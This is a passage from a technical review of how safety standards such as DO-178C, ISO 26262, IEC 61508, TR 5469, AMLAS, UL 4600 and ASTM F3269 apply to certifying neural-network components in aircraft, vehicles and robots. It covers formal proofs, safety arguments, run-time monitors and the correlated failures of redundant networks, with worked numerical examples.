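The stopping-distance network shows how the two kinds of evidence complement each other. On each side of 60 m/s its output is a straight line, and *v*²/4 curves below that line by at most 25 m. This proves that the network meets its 30 m requirement at every speed in the domain, so checking the network doesn't require a sample of landings. Landings are still needed to check whether real brakes follow *v*²/4, as they would be for a conventional program.

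DO-178C already has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers use proof in place of some tests. To use it for a learned component at level A or B, a developer would have to deal with several remaining gaps:

- The property has to be right, and the system has to reject inputs outside the region that the proof covers.
- The proof has to hold for the installed model. Many tools reason about exact numbers, while avionics processors round. If the proof leaves a margin of 0.5 in the score, the developer can show that rounding never changes the score by that much.
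- The verification tool may need qualification. Some tools write out a proof that a much smaller program can check, which would leave less to qualify.

A network that replaces a table has the best prospects, because the table provides a specification. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues in the French aerospace industry proposed a hybrid version of ACAS Xu. They would prove, one small region at a time, that the network's advice agrees with the tables, and keep the tables for the regions where the proof fails. The network then doesn't have to match the tables everywhere, and the remaining tables take less memory than the full set.

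A developer can prove less about the helicopter weight estimator, even though it is also fairly small. No formula gives the true weight from the sensor readings, so evidence of the estimator's accuracy has to come from test flights. The developer could still try to prove that the estimate never leaves the range of possible weights, or that a small sensor error never changes it by more than a set amount.

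EASA keeps its limit at level C because it wants methods and operating experience that are still missing. For table replacements and other small numerical functions, proof could supply many of those methods, but not the operating experience.

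## Choosing methods case by case in a safety argument

A developer who can't prove that a camera network finds every obstacle has to combine weaker evidence, such as data checks, tests, partial proofs and a monitor, and explain why the combination is enough. Many engineers who work on cars and industrial machinery would base approval mainly on this explanation, which they call a safety argument or safety case. It sets out, in a structured way, how the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe.

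Railway engineers have written safety arguments for decades, alongside lists of recommended methods. Learned components make these arguments more important because many of the listed methods are meant for code that a person wrote.

### Methods graded by SIL and ASIL

DO-178C grades results and leaves the choice of method to the developer, whereas IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mostly grade the methods. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of how ISO 26262 grades ways of handling software errors.

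| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a failed calculation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Independent parallel redundancy | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
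| Correcting codes for data | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer can replace a highly recommended method with another one, but has to justify the choice.

IEC 61508 also has the grade "not recommended", which its 2010 edition gives to "artificial intelligence – fault correction" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats the entry as applying to AI in general. The paper's reasons are that AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification.

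The entry's full name suggests a narrower meaning. It comes between graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration in the standard's list of architectural techniques, and both of those change how software runs after a fault. The entry therefore seems to cover software that uses AI to work around faults, not software that finds people in an image. *AI at work* (2021) states that IEC 61508 does not consider learning systems. The entry is under review for a future edition, but until it changes, a cautious assessor can cite it against a network at SIL 2, and the developer will have to argue that it doesn't apply.

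ISO 26262 has no such entry, so *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* concludes that the standard allows AI by not mentioning it. This permission is of little use if the standard's methods don't work on a trained model.

### What carries over from ISO 26262

Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested how well those methods work in two assessments. In the first, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to single components. They sorted the 34 by whether a developer could use them on a trained model.

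Some techniques work unchanged. A tester can try inputs at the edges of the permitted range without knowing what is inside the component, and can inject faults into a network by changing its weights. Others need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% don't apply to a trained model, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes, because a network has no variable names. Most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are for the lower ASILs, so developers get the least help at the strictest levels.

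The second assessment covers 83 methods, eight more than the first, apparently because the first count left out the standard's eight coding guidelines. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated the share of methods a developer could still use in two situations, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
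|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write a full specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A full specification exists, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The ACAS Xu networks are in the second situation, because lookup tables specify their answers. A network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a full specification nor an interpretable model. The assessment gives no figure for networks that lack both, but the share of methods that remain can't be higher than in either row, so it is at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

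These percentages measure how much of the standard still applies, so losing half the methods doesn't make a component half as safe. They are also dated, because they refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and tools for verifying networks have improved greatly since 2018. The mismatch remains because nobody has fully specified what a pedestrian looks like.

Salay and Czarnecki amended three of the standard's requirements and wrote twelve new ones. Among other things, the developer would have to:

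- use ordinary programming whenever a full specification is possible
- write down whatever can be specified, for example that nothing over eight feet tall is a pedestrian
- choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job
- show that the model relies on features that cause the right answer, not ones that merely accompany it
- check that the model passed or failed each test for the right reason.

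None of the twelve is graded by ASIL. The level matters mainly because it limits the error rate the developer may accept. Accepting any errors departs from ISO 26262, which treats every failed software test as serious at every ASIL. Almost any useful network fails some tests, so the developer has to argue that the remaining failures are tolerable.

The 2017 assessment proposes a more general remedy, in which the standard would require developers to achieve the intent of a technique instead of using the technique itself. The rule about variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted ways of making the component clear. The developer would then need a safety argument to show that the chosen method achieves the intent.

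### Classifying a component under TR 5469

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its scheme helps developers decide how far existing safety standards are enough, starting with where the AI is used.

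| Usage level | Where the AI is used |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Only as a development tool, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Only as a development tool, for a function that can't |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
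| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it |

The developer then assigns a technology class. In Class I, existing standards are enough. In Class II, they cover part of the work and the developer can find other methods for the rest. In Class III, no known methods are enough. Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. For example, the code library that multiplies a network's matrices may be Class I, while the network itself is Class II or III.

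At usage level D, existing methods are enough for any class. At all other levels, a Class II element needs additional requirements chosen for the application, and a Class III element has no accepted route to approval.

One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network turns camera images into estimates of distance. Ordinary code builds a three-dimensional view from them, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. The classification goes as follows:

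1. The network is part of a safety function and its output can stop the robot without human approval, so its usage level is A1.
2. Existing standards cover the ordinary code but not the network. Additional methods can fill the gap, which makes the network Class II.
3. The developer lists the properties the network needs, such as robustness and the ability to cope with a warehouse unlike those in the training data.
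4. For each property, the developer chooses methods and acceptance criteria.
5. An overall argument explains why meeting those criteria makes the risk acceptable.

Step 4 requires the most judgement. The document suggests measuring performance on single pixels, whole images, sequences of images or the entire data set, but sets no thresholds. Suppose an image has 640 × 480 pixels and the fork of a parked truck covers 600 of them. A network that misses the fork completely can still get 99.8% of the pixels right. A measure based on whole images would reveal the miss.

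A measure based on sequences of images reflects safety most closely. If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and takes ten images a second, it advances 15 cm between images. If it first sees the fork 3 m away and needs 1.2 m to stop, the network has 12 images in which to detect it. The robot will hit the fork if the network misses it in all 12, but not if it misses it in only one.

The scheme does not take the SIL into account. A protective stop at SIL 1 and one at SIL 3 would both be A1 and Class II, so the developer would have to decide how much more evidence the SIL 3 stop needs.

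Developers can also disagree about the usage level. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed two models for ships that refuel with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the models forecast how it will spread, so that operators can act before the gas becomes flammable. If it does become flammable, a separate conventional system shuts down refuelling, whatever the models predict. The team classified its models as level D because they can't interfere with the shutdown system.

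Level C looks more accurate, because a good forecast reduces how often the shutdown system has to act and a falsely reassuring one increases it. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as its example of level C. Level D accepts existing methods for any technology and allows a model to keep learning in service, whereas level C allows no learning in service and requires a Class II model to meet additional requirements.

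### Successors for industry and road vehicles

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 1, which entered the work programme in May 2024, will contain the requirements. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives worked examples. Comments on a draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

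The car industry's own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came out earlier, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, ISO 21448 covers a pedestrian detector that runs without faults but doesn't recognise someone in a wheelchair.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, choose measures for its design, data and testing, and defend these choices in an assurance argument. A publicly available specification, or PAS, is a provisional document that ISO must confirm, convert or withdraw within a few years.

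### AMLAS, stage by stage

Neither document gives a ready-made argument. The most detailed template for one is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. The last column applies its six stages to the warehouse robot, with invented figures.

| Stage | What the developer does | Warehouse robot |
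|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and gives the component its share of the system's safety requirements | The robot must stop before it hits anything in its path |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that share into measurable performance and robustness | The network detects 99.9% of obstacles in time, in bright and dim light |
| 3. Data management | Specifies and collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Images include forks, ladders and people kneeling on the floor |
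| 4. Model learning | Trains and compares models, and records the reasons for each choice | A slower network wins because it misses fewer thin objects |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model with data that its developers have not seen, and may use formal methods | A separate team stages 3,000 encounters |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in the system, and plans for wrong outputs | The robot slows down when the camera image is unclear |

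These stages are similar to EASA's, but their main product is different. For each stage, AMLAS provides a pattern of claims that the developer adapts to the component and supports with evidence. The parts join into one argument. A shortened version for the robot might look like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before it hits anything | Brake tests, and the four claims below |
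| The network detects at least 99.9% of obstacles in time | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which gives 95% confidence |
| The encounters resemble those in service | A comparison with a year of records from 20 warehouses |
| The encounters did not influence training | A separate test team, and records of who had access to the images |
| The installed network behaves like the tested one | The same encounters on the robot's own computer |

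A reviewer who reads the third claim may ask about glass doors. Suppose only two of the 20 warehouses have them, and none of the 3,000 encounters includes one. The developer can stage more encounters that include glass doors, exclude buildings with glass doors from the operational design domain, or add a sensor that detects glass. A developer working from a list of methods might have marked performance testing as done without considering glass doors. But even with the safety argument, the gap went unnoticed until a reviewer thought of it.

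### How UL 4600 differs

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives reviewers more guidance on what to ask. UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. It covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maintenance and software updates, as well as the people nearby, whereas AMLAS deals with the learned component. A manufacturer could use an AMLAS argument as one branch of a larger UL 4600 safety case.

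The standard has long lists of topics that the safety case should address, along with common pitfalls. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer can omit others if they don't fit the product or if there is a documented reason. The standard prescribes no particular development process and sets no pass mark for performance. An assessor independent of the developer checks the safety case.

UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep testing the argument while the robot is in service. If the safety case assumes that a person steps in front of the robot at most once a day, the developer has to count how often this happens. A count of five a day undermines the argument even if the robot has never hit anyone.

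### Making a stricter level demand more

Neither AMLAS nor UL 4600 has its own criticality levels. A developer can take an ASIL or SIL from another standard, but still has to decide what that level changes in the safety argument.

The numerical targets are the easiest to change. For example, a robot in a hospital corridor might have to pass 30,000 encounters without a miss, while one working among trained staff might have to pass 3,000. The assessor can also be more independent. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 already require more independence at stricter levels, and at the strictest levels the assessor must come from outside the group that developed the product.

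Claims without numbers are harder to scale by criticality level. Nobody can measure how much more convincing the claim that "the encounters resemble those in service" has to be at SIL 3 than at SIL 2. At the higher level, the developer could require two unrelated kinds of evidence for each important claim, or leave fewer doubts unanswered. Both are sensible, but neither standard specifies how much is enough, so the strictness of a level depends largely on the assessor.

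*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, by Simon Diemert and colleagues (2023), proposes keeping the ordinary SIL and adding a rating for the complexity of the task. The rating depends on how varied the inputs are and how far they determine the output. The SIL and the complexity rating together give an "AI-SIL", which the developer uses to select methods.

The two-altimeter alert and a camera that looks for runways show why this might help. Even at the same SIL, engineers can verify the alert completely but not the camera's network, so it makes sense to demand additional kinds of evidence for the camera. The scheme also gives designers a reason to give learned components narrower tasks.

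*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for leaving the SIL unchanged. It treats a control system as a black box when setting the SIL, because the harm from a wrong output is the same whatever produced it. Diemert and colleagues can accept this, since they change only the work that follows from the SIL. Their proposal is weaker in how it links levels to methods. There is no evidence yet that the methods for one AI-SIL remove more errors than those for the level below, so for now the grades would rest on expert judgement, as those in the older standards do.

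### Rail, defence, space and medicine

Railways have long experience with both safety arguments and SILs, but *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that they don't currently use AI where high SILs are essential, such as for detecting obstacles on the track. It gives examples of critical functions from the Copenhagen metro, where speed control and the interlocking that prevents conflicting train movements are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3.

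The US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how severe a failure could be and how much control the software has. If a failure could be catastrophic, software that controls hardware by itself gets the strictest index, 1, and software that only supplies information for an operator's decision gets 3. At index 1, the developer has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out detailed safety tests. Index 3 does not require the analysis of design and code. The standard was not written for learned components, but this grading suits them fairly well, because analysing the code reveals less about a network than the other steps do. For a network at index 1, the developer would have to replace the code analysis with something else and argue that the substitute is good enough.

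NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. The safety case must cover the hazards, protections against them, operating conditions and remaining risk. NASA also warns that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles.

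Some of NASA's advice shows how hard it is to replace the old methods. Because ordinary code coverage doesn't work for neural networks, NASA wants projects to show that each component of a network affects the output. The faulty two-altimeter network would pass this check, since both of its neurons affect the score.

European space projects grade software from A to D by the consequences of failure. They have had a machine learning handbook since 2024, but handbooks in that system are only advisory.

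Medical device makers follow a risk management process, ISO 14971, instead of a table of methods. ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying this process to devices that use machine learning. The guidance excludes large language models and other generative AI, so makers of devices that use them have to work out more of the safety argument themselves.

### Do safety arguments persuade too easily?

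Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases in 2011 on the grounds that people who have to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have engineers concentrate on finding ways the system could cause harm.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed shortly before the fire, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A team whose network has performed well for two years could easily make the same assumption.

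A second objection is that two assessors may judge the same argument differently. Tambon and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Overarching Properties, which lack a clear checklist. The disagreement over usage levels C and D in the hydrogen project is a small example. It concerned a definition of a few lines, while a full safety case may contain hundreds of claims.

Supporters of safety arguments have a good reply to the objection about bias. A list of methods also depends on an argument, but most of that argument is unwritten, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the one behind DO-178C. Critics can at least challenge a written argument directly. Developers can also record every doubt about a claim and keep each doubt open until someone has answered it, which makes looking for flaws part of their job.

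The reply about uneven judgement is less convincing. Independent assessors and shared templates make judgements more consistent, but there is little evidence on how consistent they become, or on whether safety arguments produce safer products than lists of methods do. UL 4600 tries to reduce the unevenness by giving every assessor the same long list of topics and pitfalls. This is a checklist again, although most of its entries are questions for the developer to answer rather than methods to apply.

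## Limiting what the learned component is trusted with

A safety argument is easier to defend when it claims less about the learned component. Suppose the warehouse robot also has a laser scanner, and ordinary code stops the motor whenever the scanner detects something closer than 1.2 m. The developer then has to show that the scanner and the code work, but if the learned component misses a fork in the camera image, that error no longer causes a collision by itself. Many safety engineers would design every critical system this way.

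### Safe use of an untrusted part

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the fullest case for limiting trust in the learned component in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Taking traditional critical systems such as aircraft flight control as their model, they argue that engineers who build dependable systems need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and what removes or contains each one. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and passing tests doesn't supply the understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should minimise trust in the network and surround it with several layers of simpler parts that guard it, so that no single failure causes an accident.

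In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They think that trying to make the model itself trustworthy usually gives little credible assurance. Most of EASA's learning objectives try to do this, although EASA also wants protection around the model when the evidence is insufficient.

A guard often needs to perceive its surroundings. Ordinary code can check whether a car is about to exceed a speed limit, but it can't check whether the neural network processing the camera images has missed a child. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and allow the guard to use AI as long as it differs from the main system and is demonstrably more reliable. This is a large concession, because someone then has to demonstrate a learned guard's reliability with methods that Bloomfield and Rushby consider weak.

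A guard also does not make a poor network useful. If the guard switches off a landing aid on every tenth approach, the aid may be safe, but no airline would buy it. Developers therefore still need good data and careful training.

### A monitor with a conventional fallback

The best-known aviation standard for guards is ASTM International's F3269, which calls the method run-time assurance. The idea goes back to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, well-understood controller protects a more capable one. The current edition of the standard is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft behind it. The last column below assumes that the function could cause a catastrophe.

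| Part | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal conditions, and may be a network | No fixed minimum |
| Input manager | Checks data from untrusted sources before the other parts use them | A |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both for misbehaviour | A |
| Switch | Disconnects the complex function when the monitor triggers | A |
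| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state, perhaps with lower performance | A |

Suppose a network flies an inspection drone that descends at up to 5 m/s and must stay at least 30 m above the ground. The monitor and switch need half a second to react, during which the drone sinks 2.5 m. The recovery function then slows the descent at 2.5 m/s², which takes another 5 m (5² ÷ (2 × 2.5)). The monitor therefore has to trigger at 37.5 m or higher. The developer can verify all of this without knowing anything about the network, because a conventional altimeter measures the drone's height.

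At every point where the complex function may operate, the standard also requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or prohibit operation there. A network that copes with winds of 15 m/s is therefore limited to 10 m/s if that is all the recovery function can handle.

In return, the developer can change the network after certification while the approval stays mostly the same, which would ease the retraining problem considerably. Evidence about the network still has some value. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on autopilots that gave partial credit for assurance work a developer had already done on the complex function.

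ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. The standard's worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a system that prevents collisions with the ground.

### Checking each answer

A checker can inspect the network's answers before anything acts on them, instead of watching the aircraft. This works best when the right answers are known. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built checkers for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems whose networks compress large lookup tables, as in ACAS Xu.

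1. The developer runs the network on every entry in the original table.
2. Wherever the network gives the wrong advice, the developer stores the right advice in a small correction table.
3. In service, ordinary code looks in the correction table first, and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and gave the right advice for at least 97% of the entries. Including the correction table, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller. The high criticality level applies to the correction table and lookup code. Because the developer has checked every entry, nobody has to trust the training.

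The guarantee covers only the points in the original table. If the table has entries for 1,000 and 1,100 feet, the system must either round an intruder's 1,050 feet to a checked point or rely on a separate proof that covers the gap. The hybrid design that French engineers proposed in 2021 used such proofs. The full collision avoidance standards also cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as these simplified systems.

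When a learned component interprets camera images, a checker can test only some aspects of its output. In the landing system of Durand and colleagues, ordinary software checks whether the detected runway is the expected one and whether its corners are geometrically consistent. A runway 45 m wide spans about 1.3 degrees from 2 km away, and a 23 m taxiway spans only 0.7 degrees, so a checker given the distance can reject the taxiway. A parallel runway of the same width would pass this width test, but satellite navigation accurate to 10 m would show that it is 200 m too far left.

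The same checker can't detect a 5 m error, because the satellite position is no more accurate than that. If it were, the aircraft could land by satellite without the camera. The checker can be assigned the high criticality level for the hazard of landing on the wrong strip, but the system still relies on the network to avoid smaller errors, which could put a wheel off the runway.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

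When the component's output can't be checked, a monitor can examine its input instead. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors in OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark. They measured how often a detector gives an unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a familiar one. Random guessing would achieve 50%. For a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs, the best detectors that needed no retraining reached about 96% on clearly different images, such as close-ups of textures, and about 78% on images of similar but unknown objects. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these results correspond to the following miss rates.

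| Unfamiliar images | Missed with 5% false alarms | Missed with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 20% | 44% |
| Similar to the training images | 71% | 89% |

Newer methods do somewhat better, but the pattern matters for the landing aid because most of its unfamiliar inputs will resemble its training images. A runway with unusual markings, for example, looks far more like those images than a texture does.

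False alarms outnumber real ones when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose one approach in 1,000 takes place in clearly unfamiliar conditions, and the detector has a 5% false alarm rate per approach. In 100,000 approaches, it will catch 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, or about 62 for each real one. If every alarm means abandoning the landing, an airline with 1,000 landings a day will abandon about 50 of them unnecessarily. Each abandoned landing uses extra fuel and time, and climbing away from the runway when close to the ground has its own risks. If the alarm is only a warning, crews will learn to ignore it.

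False alarm rates per image need to be even lower. A camera that takes six images a second produces 360 in a one-minute approach. If each image has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, 97% of approaches would have at least one. The developer can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but this delays the response to real ones.

Even with the 20% miss rate, the danger from unfamiliar inputs falls only by a factor of five, far less than the factor of 100 between levels C and B.

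A more basic objection is that a network may read an unfamiliar sign correctly and misread a familiar one. In 2023 Joris Guérin and colleagues showed that detectors with excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs could still be poor at catching a network's mistakes. They recommend evaluating a monitor by the wrong answers it rejects. This is a better measure for a safety case because wrong answers cause the accidents.

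### Two networks and the arithmetic of independence

A designer without a conventional checker may install two different networks and have the system act only when they agree. Neither network then has to meet the high criticality level alone, but the comparison code must meet it, and the designer must justify the claim that the networks fail independently with the rigor that level requires.

If two networks each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). If instead 10% of each network's failures have a cause that affects both, such as low sun on a wet runway, the shared causes produce a joint failure once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 10⁻³). The remaining failures add (0.9 × 10⁻³)², or less than one in a million. The total is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times the independent rate. A third network hardly helps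 if the same causes affect all three.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a similar formula for two networks that each fail with a small probability *p*:

joint failure ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With *p* at one in 1,000, the results are:

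| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 |

A developer who wants to use the first row has to justify it with data. To show with 95% confidence that two networks fail together at most once in a million demands, the developer needs about three million independent tests of the pair without a joint failure. A single network with the same target would need as many. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly conclude that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Redundancy may make the system safer, but it reduces testing only if the authority accepts independence on other grounds.

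### How often different models fail together

Separately written versions of ordinary software can fail on the same inputs. In the 1970s, researchers proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of them, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes such shared failures partly to gaps in the specification, which programmers with similar training tend to misread in the same way. For learned components, the labelling rules and the list of operating conditions play much the same role as the specification.

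Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect on small image classifiers. Pairs of networks trained on the same data to read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights barely changed it. Training them on separate data lowered it only to 0.58, even when the architectures and starting weights also differed. A special training method could force the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

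Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found the same tendency across several kinds of model. Errors were most strongly correlated between models with similar algorithms, and they also coincided when models shared training data or started from the same pre-trained model. A shared pre-trained model is easy to overlook, because two suppliers may each adapt the same public network.

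Using different sensors helps more. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar (laser ranging) detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table compares the detectors' counts with those expected if they missed objects independently, and makes the same comparison for the letter readers with separate data, architectures and starting weights.

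| Pair | Each fails on | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letter readers | 10% and 10% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Camera and lidar, all distances | 54% and 40% | 21% | 31% |
| Camera and lidar, within 10 m | 19% and 16% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

(The joint figure for the letter readers is calculated from their correlation and accuracy.) Within 10 m, the correlation between camera and lidar failures is only about 0.16. Distance explains part of the higher overall correlation, since both sensors are less reliable on far objects. But even at close range, the two detectors miss the same object almost twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

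All these models fail far more often than would be acceptable in an avionics product. Nobody has shown that the correlations stay the same when failures are rare. They could fall as developers remove the common errors, or rise if the remaining errors come from images that every model gets wrong. Until someone measures the correlations on networks that rarely fail, assuming they are near zero is optimistic.

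Some shared causes of failure lie outside the models. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines them. Engineers can often separate the channels well enough to prevent this. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes, however, that using different sensor principles can reduce shared weaknesses in performance but not remove them.

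### ASIL decomposition

In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets a developer split a safety requirement with a high automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) between two parts as follows, where QM means ordinary quality management without any ASIL.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

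The two parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original safety requirement by itself. The targets for random hardware failures stay at the original level. When one part performs the function and the other guards it, the standard recommends giving the guard the higher level.

The D + QM split suits a steering assistant that could swerve a car at motorway speed. A network developed to QM computes the steering force, and conventional code developed to ASIL D limits that force to what a driver can easily overcome. The limiter prevents a dangerous swerve whatever the network outputs, so only the conventional code has to meet ASIL D.

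For pedestrian detection, a developer might want to assign ASIL B to both a camera network and a lidar network. The detectors that Cao and colleagues tested would not qualify, even if their failures were independent. Each misses more than 15% of labelled objects within 10 m (some of them partly hidden), so neither could meet a demanding safety requirement alone. Better detectors might, but the developer would still have to address the causes of failure they share.

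### How much credit an architecture earns

Suppose a landing aid guides the crew in fog, and undetected wrong guidance would be hazardous, so the function needs level B. One design uses a neural network to estimate position from camera images and a conventional checker to compare that estimate with a radio landing beam. Another design, for airports without a beam, uses two such networks and code that compares their estimates.

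| Rule | Network and conventional checker | Two networks and a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754A | Network D and checker B, or both C | Both networks C, if they are independent |
| ASTM F3269 | No fixed level for the network; monitor, switch and fallback B | Possible only if the monitor can itself reach B |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Network at the level that the system assessment gives it, up to C | Every item B if they form one learned component, so not acceptable for now |

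EASA doesn't allow a lower level for any item inside a learned component. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its position, a network also doesn't get a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. The system's safety assessment can still give the whole component a modest level at the start, as in Durand and colleagues' landing system, where conventional subsystems limit the runway detector. A checker can therefore affect the level only if it is outside the component, which rules out a second network inside it. The two-network monitor in *Runway Sign Classifier* uses level D networks to argue for level C, which relies on a reduction that EASA doesn't allow.

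Designers who favour the conventional rule can point out that aviation has granted this kind of credit for decades. They can also point out that EASA's rule, by giving no such credit, gives them little reason to add a second network and could lead them to leave out a useful protection. Even the correlated letter readers failed together less often than one failed alone (6.5% against 10%).

The measurements support EASA's position on the narrower question of how much credit to give. A reduction from B to C means each part needs a much weaker case because the other is supposed to catch its errors, but two camera networks catch far fewer of each other's errors than the conventional rule assumes. The argument against credit is much weaker when the second part is the radio beam, which shares no images, labels or training with the camera. It would make more sense to base the credit on what the two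 parts share than on which side of a boundary the second part lies.

### Where perception leaves no simpler checker

At a small airfield with no radio beam, and with satellite signals jammed, only the camera can locate the runway. The landing aid still has a good recovery function, because the aircraft can climb away without seeing the runway, but it lacks a monitor that can detect when to trigger that climb.

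Under ASTM F3269, a person can act as the recovery function. In clear weather, the pilot can do this by taking over when they see that the camera's runway outline lies on a taxiway. In fog, the pilot can't see the runway, so they need the landing aid but can't check it.

A second sensor, such as an infrared camera or radar, could provide the different kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby allow. Turning its images into a runway position would probably take another network, so the developer would again have to prove that two learned parts rarely fail together. Excluding fog from the operational design domain is simpler and safer, but the landing aid would be most valuable in fog.

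Under the coverage rule of ASTM F3269, the aircraft may not use the landing aid in conditions where no adequate monitor covers it. To get approval for those conditions, the developer needs evidence about the network itself that supports the full criticality level.

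## Whether process or testing can deliver the failure rates that levels imply

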